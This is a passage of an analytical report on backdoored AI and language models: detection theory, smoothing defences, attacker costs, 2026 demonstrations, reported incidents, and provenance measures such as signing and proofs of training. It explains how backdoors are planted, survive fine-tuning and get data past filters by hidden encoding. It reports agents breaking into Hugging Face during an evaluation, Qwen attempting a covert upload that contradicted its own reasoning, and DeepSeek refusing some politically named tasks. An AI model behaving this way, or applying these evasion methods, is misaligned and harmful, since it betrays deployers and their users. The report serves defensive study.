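where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender does well when ε is far below 1/VC. So a rarer trigger is easier to catch in this game, the reverse of what happens in random testing. An inflexible class can change its answer on very few inputs only by means of a strange function, and the defender can notice the strangeness.

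To test an input, the defender records the suspect function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and learns a new function from them. A sample this small has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed. The defender then compares the two functions' answers on the input being tested, repeats the process with fresh samples, and takes the majority result.

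This method can take far too long. The table shows what Christiano and colleagues found for defenders whose running time has to stay reasonable.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, by learning and voting |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
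| Logical circuits of moderate size but little depth | Unknown |
| All logical circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

A defender can protect a decision tree simply by counting the yes-or-no tests it applies to each input before giving an answer. Suppose the tree has 1,000 possible end points and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in a trillion. A random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching an end point 20 or more tests deep. But singling out so few inputs takes about 40 tests, counting those in the original and backdoored trees together. If the original tree applies fewer than 20 tests to the trigger, as it nearly always will, the backdoored tree must apply more than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more tests.

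The negative result for circuits uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The function without a backdoor is a scrambled pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. In the backdoored version, the attacker removes the part of the key needed for the trigger, x*, and writes in the wrong output for that input. The defender has the whole program and knows x*, but can't tell that the output for x* is wrong because the correct output looks random.

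Neural networks can reproduce any logical circuit, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. Some useful networks may still be protectable, because a task like judging a loan application usually involves some clue to the right decision, while the functions in the proof provide none. The positive results also assume a random trigger. Real attackers choose their own, as with the sticker on the stop sign, and Christiano and colleagues point out that detection is much harder then.

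### How far the proofs reach

The white-box theorems for specific networks cover only those with a single hidden layer of random features and deeper ones with a fixed random first layer. Large language models are neither, because their first layer is a table of learned numbers for each token, and training normally changes the later layers too. Training overwrites the random numbers it starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested looking for a backdoor that an attacker could plant in those starting numbers and that would survive training, but they did not have one. Even ordinary image classifiers usually break the second constraint of Bogdanov and colleagues, because they have to compress their results into a short list of categories.

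Kalavasis and co-authors came closer in 2024 by using obfuscation to plant white-box backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and even the models without backdoors in this proof must contain obfuscated circuits. A deployer who found such a circuit in an ordinary language model would immediately be suspicious. The proof establishes only that the deployer couldn't tell which models were backdoored if all of them contained such circuits.

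In the same year, Draguns and co-authors proposed "unelicitable" backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These backdoors use cryptographic circuits designed to prevent anyone without the key from activating the payload. Bogdanov and colleagues group this paper with experimental work that offers no proof of undetectability.

Two papers from May 2026 cover image classifiers that people might use in practice. Choudhary and co-authors plant a backdoor in already trained classifiers and argue that no efficient test can detect it. Their argument relies on the same kind of problem as the 2022 ReLU construction. Eggen and co-authors hide their backdoor in a classifier's internal representations and report that it withstood several defences applied after training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe both approaches as more practical than their own but with weaker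 guarantees.

A backdoor can also be undetectable but nearly useless to the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues claimed that their 2022 random-feature backdoor had an advantage over natural adversarial examples. But Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that its strength is below 1, meaning that an outsider without the key can efficiently find more powerful alterations than the key provides. Since no efficient test can tell the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, the outsider's method must work on both. A bank using this kind of classifier would therefore be seriously vulnerable even if its supplier was honest.

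The signature-based backdoor works on many more models, because the attacker can attach the checking circuit to almost any model. Customers who use a model through an API therefore can't rule out such a backdoor, however many queries they send. For deployers who have the weights of an ordinary language model, no one has proved that a scanner can succeed or that it can't.

The proofs also apply to only some attackers. Tampering with the random numbers requires control over training, so only a malicious supplier can do it. An intermediary who republishes a model could add a checking circuit, since this doesn't require the training data. An outsider who poisons the training data by planting documents on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoned data to leave statistical traces that would make a backdoor detectable.

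### Defences that don't need to find the backdoor

If detection is impossible, a deployer can still try to stop the trigger from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, running the model many times, and averaging the results. If h is a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, the smoothed model is

h_σ(x) = average of h(x + t) over random noise t,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input number. Two similar inputs look much the same under enough noise, so their averages must be similar too:

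|h_σ(x) − h_σ(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This bound holds for any model, even one the supplier designed maliciously. If the trigger moves the input a distance of 1 and the deployer wants the output to move by no more than 0.1, the noise level σ has to be about 38. That might be tolerable on a loan form. If the trigger changes the requested sum by a dollar, noise of 38 dollars would hardly affect an honest decision.

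Noise also reduces accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where L is how quickly the correct answer can change with the input and d is the number of input numbers. The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region, which is seldom true of real data, but a deployer can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly. The deployer also has to run the model many times on each input. The paper's bound requires about 74,000 runs to get within 0.01 of the true average with 95% confidence, or about 740 to get within 0.1, which is still a lot for a large model.

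An attacker who knows the noise level σ can evade the defence by making larger changes to the input, or by encoding the signature with an error-correcting code so that the circuit still detects it after noise has damaged part of it. The deployer could add more noise, but enough noise would make the model useless on honest inputs too. Smoothing therefore works best against an attacker who must keep the changes small for some other reason, for instance because a clerk will look at the form.

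In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem with Shafer and Vafa and proved that a deployer can sometimes remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. They use random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out a function's value at one input from its values at random inputs. The simplest example is a linear function, for which

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

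for any r. A deployer who receives a suspicious x picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts. If x + r is as random as r, which is easy to arrange when the inputs are strings of bits, the model never sees the attacker's trigger. If it is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several choices of r makes an error very unlikely. This needs only black-box access, so it could work through an API.

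The method just described is local, because it cleans up one answer at a time. The paper gives an efficient local method for data whose correct labels are close to a linear function, and a global method, which produces an entire clean model, for functions made up of a few strong periodic patterns. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. A similar method for a language model would have to work out the right answer to a question about a loan, for example, from the model's answers to random strings, and it is hard to see how it could.

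## What limits the attacker, and has this happened outside the laboratory?

Most of the attacker's advantages come from acting first. After the attacker releases the model, the deployer may train it further, compress it, add instructions and filters, and connect it to systems the attacker has never seen. A backdoor that worked every time on the attacker's computer may not work after these changes, and the attacker often cannot find out whether it does.

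### What the attacker has to guess

An attacker should expect the model to be fine-tuned, and the evidence on whether backdoors survive this is mixed. Matsuoka reviews the BadAgent experiment, which planted backdoors in agents that run commands, browse the web and shop online. In every configuration, the backdoors worked on more than 85% of inputs containing the trigger, and the rate generally stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on clean data. But the researchers had poisoned half of the examples in their main experiments, so the models had learned the behaviour thoroughly. Backdoors from a few hundred planted documents faded under clean training, as described earlier.

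In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang and co-authors ask whether a deployer can remove a backdoor from a tool-using agent without knowing the trigger. Vaughan (2026) summarises the work and calls the results "encouraging but incomplete". An attacker can prepare for fine-tuning, as with the triggers that become active only after customisation, but still has to guess roughly how the deployer will fine-tune the model.

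There is less evidence on compression. Matsuoka expects that a backdoor in the weights may persist when someone converts a model to another form, but gives no success rate. Whether it persists probably depends largely on how the attacker made it. If a group of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08 and compression leaves four bits for each, the 16 possible values lie about 0.011 apart. Rounding will usually erase an edit that shifts a weight by 0.001, but it will not erase one that shifts it by 0.02. An attacker can also publish the compressed file, which avoids having to guess how someone else's compression would affect the backdoor.

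Whether a backdoor works can also depend on the deployer's instructions to the model. In ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the backdoored Qwen model worked reliably inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, but the company had trained it with that tool's own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. A bank usually keeps its system prompt private, so an attacker may have to train without it. In the experiments on subliminal learning, the student model's preference for wolves almost vanished when the familiar instructions were missing.

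Filters that an attacker can buy and practise on are a weaker obstacle. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which a triggered agent sent a user's details to an outside server and the server's replies prompted it to collect more. After a program reworded the replies, 81% to 87% of them got past filters based on two widely available products. In another experiment, TrojanStego, models hid a 32-bit secret in ordinary prose. The receiver recovered it with 87% accuracy from one text and over 97% from three. Thirty-two bits hold only four letters, so stealing a customer database this way would be slow, but a filter that inspects commands would not detect it.

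The attacker also needs a way to deliver the trigger and collect the proceeds. Matsuoka writes the conditions for stealing data as

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R,

where the model has access to a secret (S), meets the trigger (T), has the authority to act (A) and has a permitted route out (E), and the attacker can receive what it sends (R). The symbol ∧ means "and", so the theft fails if any one condition is missing. An attacker outside the organisation usually can't see which ones hold. Applicants can put a trigger in the bank's loan forms, but an outsider can't easily put one in a model that reads only staff memos. Agents that browse the web are easier to reach. In BadAgent, some triggers sat in the pages the agent visited, so the attacker never had to contact the deployer at all.

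### Exposure and reach

A supplier that plants a backdoor in an open-weight model also publishes the evidence. Anyone can keep a copy, so a discovery years later would still implicate the supplier. Suspicion alone can lose a supplier customers. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and banned them from acquiring more, although nobody had publicly shown that a DeepSeek model contained a backdoor. A supplier under pressure from its government might accept these consequences or have no choice.

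An attacker could gain a lot because one popular model reaches many deployers. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, adds that many Western companies run such models on their own machines because they don't want their data to pass through someone else's. A supplier couldn't otherwise get these companies' data.

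A larger audience makes discovery more likely. Suppose that each deployer who encounters the payload has a one in 10,000 chance of recognising it and telling others. If 100 deployers encounter it, the chance that someone exposes the backdoor is about 1%. If 50,000 do, the chance is over 99%. An attacker can avoid most of this risk by distributing the model widely but triggering the backdoor in very few deployments. The other copies behave normally, and the attacker can decide later whom to target.

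This works only while the trigger stays secret. Matsuoka points out that someone other than the person who planted a backdoor may later discover or obtain the trigger and use it. A supplier that plants a backdoor therefore risks former employees using it, unless the supplier protects it with something like the signature scheme in the previous section.

The three attackers face these problems to very different degrees.

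| Attacker | Cost | Control | Risk to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplier | Little extra for a company that is training a model anyway | Full control until release, including tests of the backdoor; continuing control if it offers the model through an API | High, because its name is on the model |
| B: outsider who poisons data | About 190,000 web pages to try for 250 planted documents, by the estimate for Olmo 3's filters | Very little; can't test the backdoor before release or influence later training | Low, because planted pages are hard to trace |
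| C: intermediary | Under $100 in the 2026 demonstrations | Full control over the altered copy, none over who downloads it | Low for an anonymous account, although the altered file remains as evidence |

Attacker B's poisoned data can also end up in a model released by a reputable developer. Bullwinkel and colleagues include the case of a well-meaning developer who unknowingly adds poisoned data to a training set. If the attack were exposed, the developer would face the consequences.

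### What the 2026 demonstrations cost

Several researchers acted as attacker C in 2026 and found the work cheap. According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the company Semgrep, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

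ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its whole project. The final training run, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, took about two and a half hours and cost about $8. The altered model misbehaved on all 50 test prompts with the trigger and chose the correct action on all 50 without it.

Other demonstrations had similar results. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports backdoors in five open-weight models with different designs. All five behaved normally on other tasks, but every change they made to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contained the payload. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* used the trigger "summarize today's meetings", which an office worker might type without any action by the attacker. Help Net Security describes BadEngram, a backdoor that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe placed in the built-in memory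 that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. It changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

These results settle the question of cost for attacker C. They are much weaker evidence of how well such an attack would work on a real deployer, because the researchers chose the model, the trigger and the surrounding software, then tested the combination themselves. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 94%. The researchers did not have to persuade a stranger to download the model or get the trigger into a stranger's system, and they had no reason to fear being caught. But an experienced attacker could spend far more than $50 and would presumably do better.

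### Has anyone done it for real?

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone using a backdoor in a language model's weights against a real deployer. Semgrep's essay *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the danger is serious but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August and found no case that went all the way from a dormant rule to widespread destruction. He found real incidents for several of the steps, but argues that together they are not evidence of the complete attack.

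Attackers target the AI supply chain with ordinary malicious code, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

The software around a model is exposed in the same way. A study of 98,380 public "skills", add-ons that give agents new abilities, confirmed 157 as malicious, according to Matsuoka. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available in the Cursor code editor's marketplace for about 11 hours. It reached at most 5,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The title uses "backdoor" in its older sense of a hidden way into a computer. The code ran automatically, without a trigger, and tried to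 give the attacker lasting access.

Someone who broke into a model-sharing site could replace a trusted supplier's files under the supplier's own name. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, which shows that this worry is reasonable. The agents tried to use their access to Hugging Face's source code to get further into its systems, but investigators found that no unauthorised file had gone out through its public models or software packages.

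### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the best-documented suspicious behaviour in released weights. CrowdStrike gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the system prompt. Many versions named a customer or place unrelated to the task, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and used another language model to rate the security of the code.

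Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers without such additions and in 27.2% with the Tibetan control system. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

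The Tibet figure would be weak evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt got 250 answers, so the increase amounts to about 20 additional vulnerable programs. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 3% of the time, or in three or four of the 120 altered versions, even if the wording had no effect. But chance would not tend to concentrate the increases in the topics that the Chinese government is most sensitive about, so the pattern is more convincing than any single number. The rating model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated. Errors at that rate would normally make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one, unless the topic affected the ratings.

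CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. CrowdStrike suggests that this association then affected the model's programming. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave worse on unrelated ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that harmless mistakes in development can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

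The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies an earlier CrowdStrike experiment of this kind as an incident of harm from biased outputs. Uren (2025) discussed the November results alongside Elon Musk's Grok on the website Lawfare, under a headline about both models toeing the party line.

 

Anyone who wanted to sabotage code for Tibetan customers could have trained a much stronger effect, but the measurements can't rule out intent. A behaviour counts as a backdoor only if somebody put it there on purpose, but a Tibetan company that uses the code faces the same risk either way.

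CrowdStrike found the effect because it knew which words to try. The company acknowledges that political bias was fairly easy to anticipate in this model. The same tests would have missed a trigger with no political meaning.

### Qwen's attempted upload

A second case arose in October 2026, when the Canadian company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA, the model instead examined the test machine and tried to upload a small file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions in that time.

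Cohere said the behaviour could be a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba's servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Outside researchers favoured the first explanation. Suppliers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains.

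Later tests also suggest a bad habit more than a planted instruction. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the destinations varied, whereas a thief would need the stolen data to arrive somewhere the thief controls. One sceptic who studied Cohere's published logs was convinced that Qwen can make up suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

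Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model in its follow-up tests by giving it the beginning of a network command to complete. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such help. Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, which is a reason to want independent confirmation, but it published its logs and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

Cohere says that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell which explanation is right. If so, a supplier that had planted a backdoor could give the same innocent explanation, and exposure would harm it less than the comparison of the three attackers suggests.

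### What the absence of cases shows

The lack of a confirmed case is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have found and confirmed one. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a particular model has a backdoor, and that the checks people have made would find 10% of backdoors and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9.1%.

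The estimate has fallen by less than one percentage point. To bring it down to 1%, the checks would have to catch about 91% of backdoors. Both starting figures are illustrative, but if the checks catch only a tenth of backdoors, a clean result lowers the estimate by at most a tenth of its value, whatever the starting estimate.

The absence of publicly known cases is more informative about how many backdoored models are in use. If each had an independent 10% chance of being publicly exposed, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9ⁿ for n models. This is 59% for five models but below 5% for 29. If the chance of exposure were 1%, it would take about 300 models to bring the chance of hearing about none below 5%. The public record is therefore consistent with either no backdoored models in use or a handful.

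An attacker's chance of being exposed is probably low, because few people look for planted triggers. Even official evaluations have focused on other problems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested how often agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. According to Matsuoka's summary, agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to steal credentials in 37% of applicable cases, send phishing messages in 48%, and download or run malware in 49%. Averages for configurations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were 3% to 4%, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss reached 27%, 48% and 28%, respectively. The test measures how easily an outsider can hijack a model, so a model with a perfectly hidden trigger could still get an excellent score.

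### The case that the threat is overstated

Normal safety training may not remove a backdoor if the company doesn't know the trigger. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, an excerpt from a news article on the experiments of Souly and colleagues, reports that 50 to 100 good examples made a backdoor much weaker and that 2,000 almost removed it. AI companies use far more examples than that in safety training. But the good examples in the experiments showed the model how to ignore the trigger, which a company can't do on purpose without knowing the trigger. The excerpt's caveat about larger models and more complex payloads, discussed earlier, is better supported.

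flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post, makes a different objection. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new fingerprint, so deployers who insist on the original release are safe from it. Those who hold the weights can also compare and probe them, whereas a supplier with an API can change the model at any time without telling anyone. This is a good answer to attacker C, provided that deployers want the original. Many don't. ProjectDiscovery notes that people routinely download "abliterated" models, which someone has edited so that they no longer refuse requests. The argument also gives no protection if the original release already has a backdoor. The blog post cites Anthropic's probes, which identified misbehaviour in its own backdoored models almost perfectly, but as explained earlier, a probe has to see the trigger at work.

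The strongest reason for doubt is that attackers usually have easier options. Matsuoka observes that a supplier hosting a model already receives its customers' prompts and needs no backdoor to keep them. An outsider can hijack a model that has no backdoor by planting instructions in a web page, and malicious code works without the attacker having to guess how the model will be fine-tuned or prompted. This may well explain why the confirmed attacks have been of these kinds, although these are also the kinds that defenders know how to find.

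The easier options don't serve every purpose. The company that sold the bank its loan classifier wants to sell loan approvals to strangers for years without touching the bank's computers again. Stolen prompts wouldn't help it do that, and breaking in for every customer would soon attract attention.

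## What would give deployers the information they lack?

The bank in the loan example had no way to check how its supplier made the classifier. Suppliers could easily provide some of the missing information, and a few already do. The rest would require suppliers either to let someone inspect their records or to use proofs that so far work only for small models.

### Signatures and component records

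The easiest thing for a deployer to establish is that a file is the one its publisher released. Microsoft and NVIDIA put this first in their joint guidance, announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The guidance covers 30 types of risk, and for tampering it advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", as Help Net Security reports. A company should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it has the original file before it tests what the model does. If there is no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

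NVIDIA describes how such a signature works. The publisher runs every file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The deployer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key, which takes little more work than reading the files once. The signature covers the configuration files and the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) as well as the weights, so the check would also fail if an intermediary changed only the chat template, as long as the publisher had included the template in the bundle.

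A signature stops attacker C from passing off an altered copy as the original, even if someone breaks into the download site, provided the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. But attacker C can still publish a fine-tune under a new name and sign that. NVIDIA's format allows publishers to certify their own keys, so a valid signature may belong to someone the deployer has never heard of. Attackers A and B don't need to get around signatures. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them on its NGC hub, so a model that already contains a backdoor still gets a valid signature.

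The technology for signing models is ready, and some companies use it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, approved a signing framework in September 2025. The advice on unsigned models suggests that many still come without a signature. Hugging Face could require signatures or mark the models that lack them, which would probably do more than further guidance.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes the two companies' latest joint project, Model Risk Bench. Released on 1 December, it is a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses and measuring whether further training has reduced them. It doesn't address provenance, and for hidden triggers it has the same limits as any other test of behaviour.

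A signature identifies a model's publisher but not what went into the model. Cisco suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials and check it with technical tests in proportion to the risk. The bill would list the base model, the datasets and any adapters or merged models. It contains only claims, and a dishonest publisher can leave something out, but if the publisher has signed it, the deployer can later prove what the publisher claimed.

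Deployers can check one of these claims themselves. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' settings, tokenizers and weights, and scores whether they share an origin. It works on any transformer with downloadable weights. Its first stage classifies two models as related if their architectures are identical. That seems premature, because anyone can train a new model using a published architecture. The later comparison of weights is better evidence. A deployer could use the kit to identify the base model of an anonymous fine-tune, but not to find out what the fine-tune's maker added.

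### Proving how the weights came about

A signature shows nothing about what happened before the publisher signed. A proof of training would cover that period. The supplier would publish hashes of its training data D, its training program P and the random numbers r that the program used, and would then prove that

W = P(D, r),

where W stands for the finished weights. This rules out editing the weights by hand after training, or training on data other than D. Attacker C couldn't give such a proof for altered weights without including the alteration in P or D. Attacker B would be unaffected, because the supplier really did train on the planted documents. Attacker A could still put poison in D or P, but would have committed to the evidence in advance, and an auditor could ask to see it.

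One way to check that a model came from the stated data and code is to run the training again. This is difficult because different graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and the rounding errors make the results drift apart. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled the rounding well enough to get identical weights on three kinds of NVIDIA processor. The larger of their two models was GPT-2, whose 117 million parameters are about 1/65 as many as Qwen2.5-7B has.

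Rerunning everything also costs about as much as the original training, so a checker might rerun only some stretches of training, starting from copies of the model that the supplier saved during the process. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the checker picks ten at random. The checker has a 40% chance of catching a supplier who cheated in 50 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching one who made a single edit by hand between two saved copies.

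A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Such a proof would make the rerun unnecessary and let the supplier keep its data and weights secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and a computer could check it in about 0.13 seconds, however long the training had taken. But producing it took 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images. At that speed, a run of 50,000 steps would need about 520 days of proving. Later work may have gone further, but the methods in these two papers were very far from handling a commercial language model.

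Proofs about the use of a finished model have reached a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves a specific model generated a specific reply. The system's developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

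The supplier first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. The customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment and can check later replies against it. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes around 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs has about 72 times the overhead per processor compared with ordinary use of the model, so a supplier would probably offer them for a sample of replies. The customer would pick the sample afterwards, so that the supplier doesn't know in advance which replies will be checked.

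With such proofs, an API customer could confirm that the model it tested in March is the one answering in November. The proofs would also reveal tampering with replies on the supplier's servers, but not a backdoor in the weights the supplier committed to. The developers warn that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

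The same numbers suggest, roughly, that a proof of training is still far off for large models. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one processor, so at that rate a trillion tokens would take about 290 years. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. Training also involves a second calculation, backwards through the network, to work out how to adjust the weights, and FlashProve doesn't cover that.

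Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead. A suitable chip can sign a report of which program it ran and on what data, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The chip does ordinary arithmetic at close to ordinary speed, so the size of the model matters much less. The difficulty is organisational, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks and the record must account for all of them. The deployer also has to trust the chip maker, and that trust could be misplaced, since researchers have designed a backdoor that is split between a model and its chip.

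*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an early-stage standard from the company OPAQUE. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. Even when it works, the standard controls where a model may run and does not show how the model was trained.

### The random numbers need checking too

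A proof of training gives much less assurance if the supplier can choose r freely, because the supplier could then hide a backdoor in the random numbers, as described earlier. Bogdanov and colleagues stress that their backdoored training is otherwise identical to honest training, including the data and every update to the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to close this gap in 2022.

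In the first, the client supplies the random numbers. It sends a short random seed, which a standard program expands into as many numbers as the training requires. The supplier then can't arrange the first layer around a secret. This is simple and adds little work, but it suits a model made for one client. A model with ten thousand deployers can't use a seed from each of them, and deployers need not trust a seed that someone else supplied.

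In the second, the supplier chooses the numbers and proves that it sampled them correctly. The proof must show where the numbers came from, because a well-made backdoor passes every efficient test of the numbers themselves. For example, the supplier could publish hashes of its data and program, then take the seed from a public source of random numbers at a time announced beforehand.

The third option is for several parties to generate the seed together. Each of k parties picks a random string of bits and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are public, they reveal the strings and combine them:

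r = r₁ ⊕ r₂ ⊕ … ⊕ r_k,

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever the two bits differ. If even one party chose its string at random and kept it secret until then, r is random, whatever the others did. Publishing the hashes first prevents the last party from choosing its string to fit the rest. It could still refuse to reveal its string if it disliked the result, but everyone would see that. A hospital association, a regulator and the supplier could do this in an afternoon.

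Controlling the seed prevents only one kind of attack by attacker A. Goldwasser and colleagues point out a more serious limit: verified training assumes the client knows what it wants the supplier to run. That may be true of a company renting computing power, but most deployers are also paying for expertise, so the supplier chooses the data and the program as well as running the training. A correct proof then shows only that the supplier followed its own plan.

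Bogdanov and colleagues also use their backdoor as a proof of origin. An honest developer plants the secret list z in the first layer and keeps it. The developer can later prove that it trained the model by revealing z. Anyone can then check with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of zeros. Nobody else can find such a list efficiently.

Revealing z also gives everyone the backdoor, so a developer can prove who trained the model this way only once. A zero-knowledge proof that the developer knows z would avoid this. It would still be odd evidence for a deployer, since it proves who trained the model by proving that they hold a key to it. The mark also doesn't replace a signature on the whole file, because an intermediary could alter only the later layers and leave the mark in place.

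### Publishing the whole pipeline

A supplier can publish everything instead of proving claims about secret data, but few do. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) points out that releasing weights doesn't make a model open source in the traditional sense, which requires the materials needed to study and rebuild it. Olmo 3 meets that stricter standard.

An open pipeline helps most against attacker B. If anyone finds a poisoned document, everyone can trace it, search for others like it and see which versions of the model were trained on them. Attacker A would have to publish the poison or make a false claim about the data that others could contradict. Against attacker C, an open pipeline adds little to what a signed copy of the original provides.

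A large group of deployers could read the 3.1 million documents from the earlier example, which would take 1,000 people about 52 hours each. But each deployer benefits if others do the reading, so each has a reason to wait.

Most of the people who examine open pipelines are researchers pursuing their own questions. Graf and colleagues could estimate how much planted text would get into Olmo 3's data only because the Allen Institute had published its filters. Their estimate was useful to defenders, but attackers can also use it to plan. Anyone who wants to poison the next version can test candidate pages against the same filters on their own computer.

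Publishing a model's weights doesn't seem to lead to much checking. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against four evaluation practices it proposed for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. These practices concern model evaluation in general, not searches for backdoors, but if publishers rarely follow them, probably few search for backdoors either.

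### Auditors with more access than customers

An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, examine what a supplier won't publish, and report only the findings. This answers much of the objection that training data are trade secrets.

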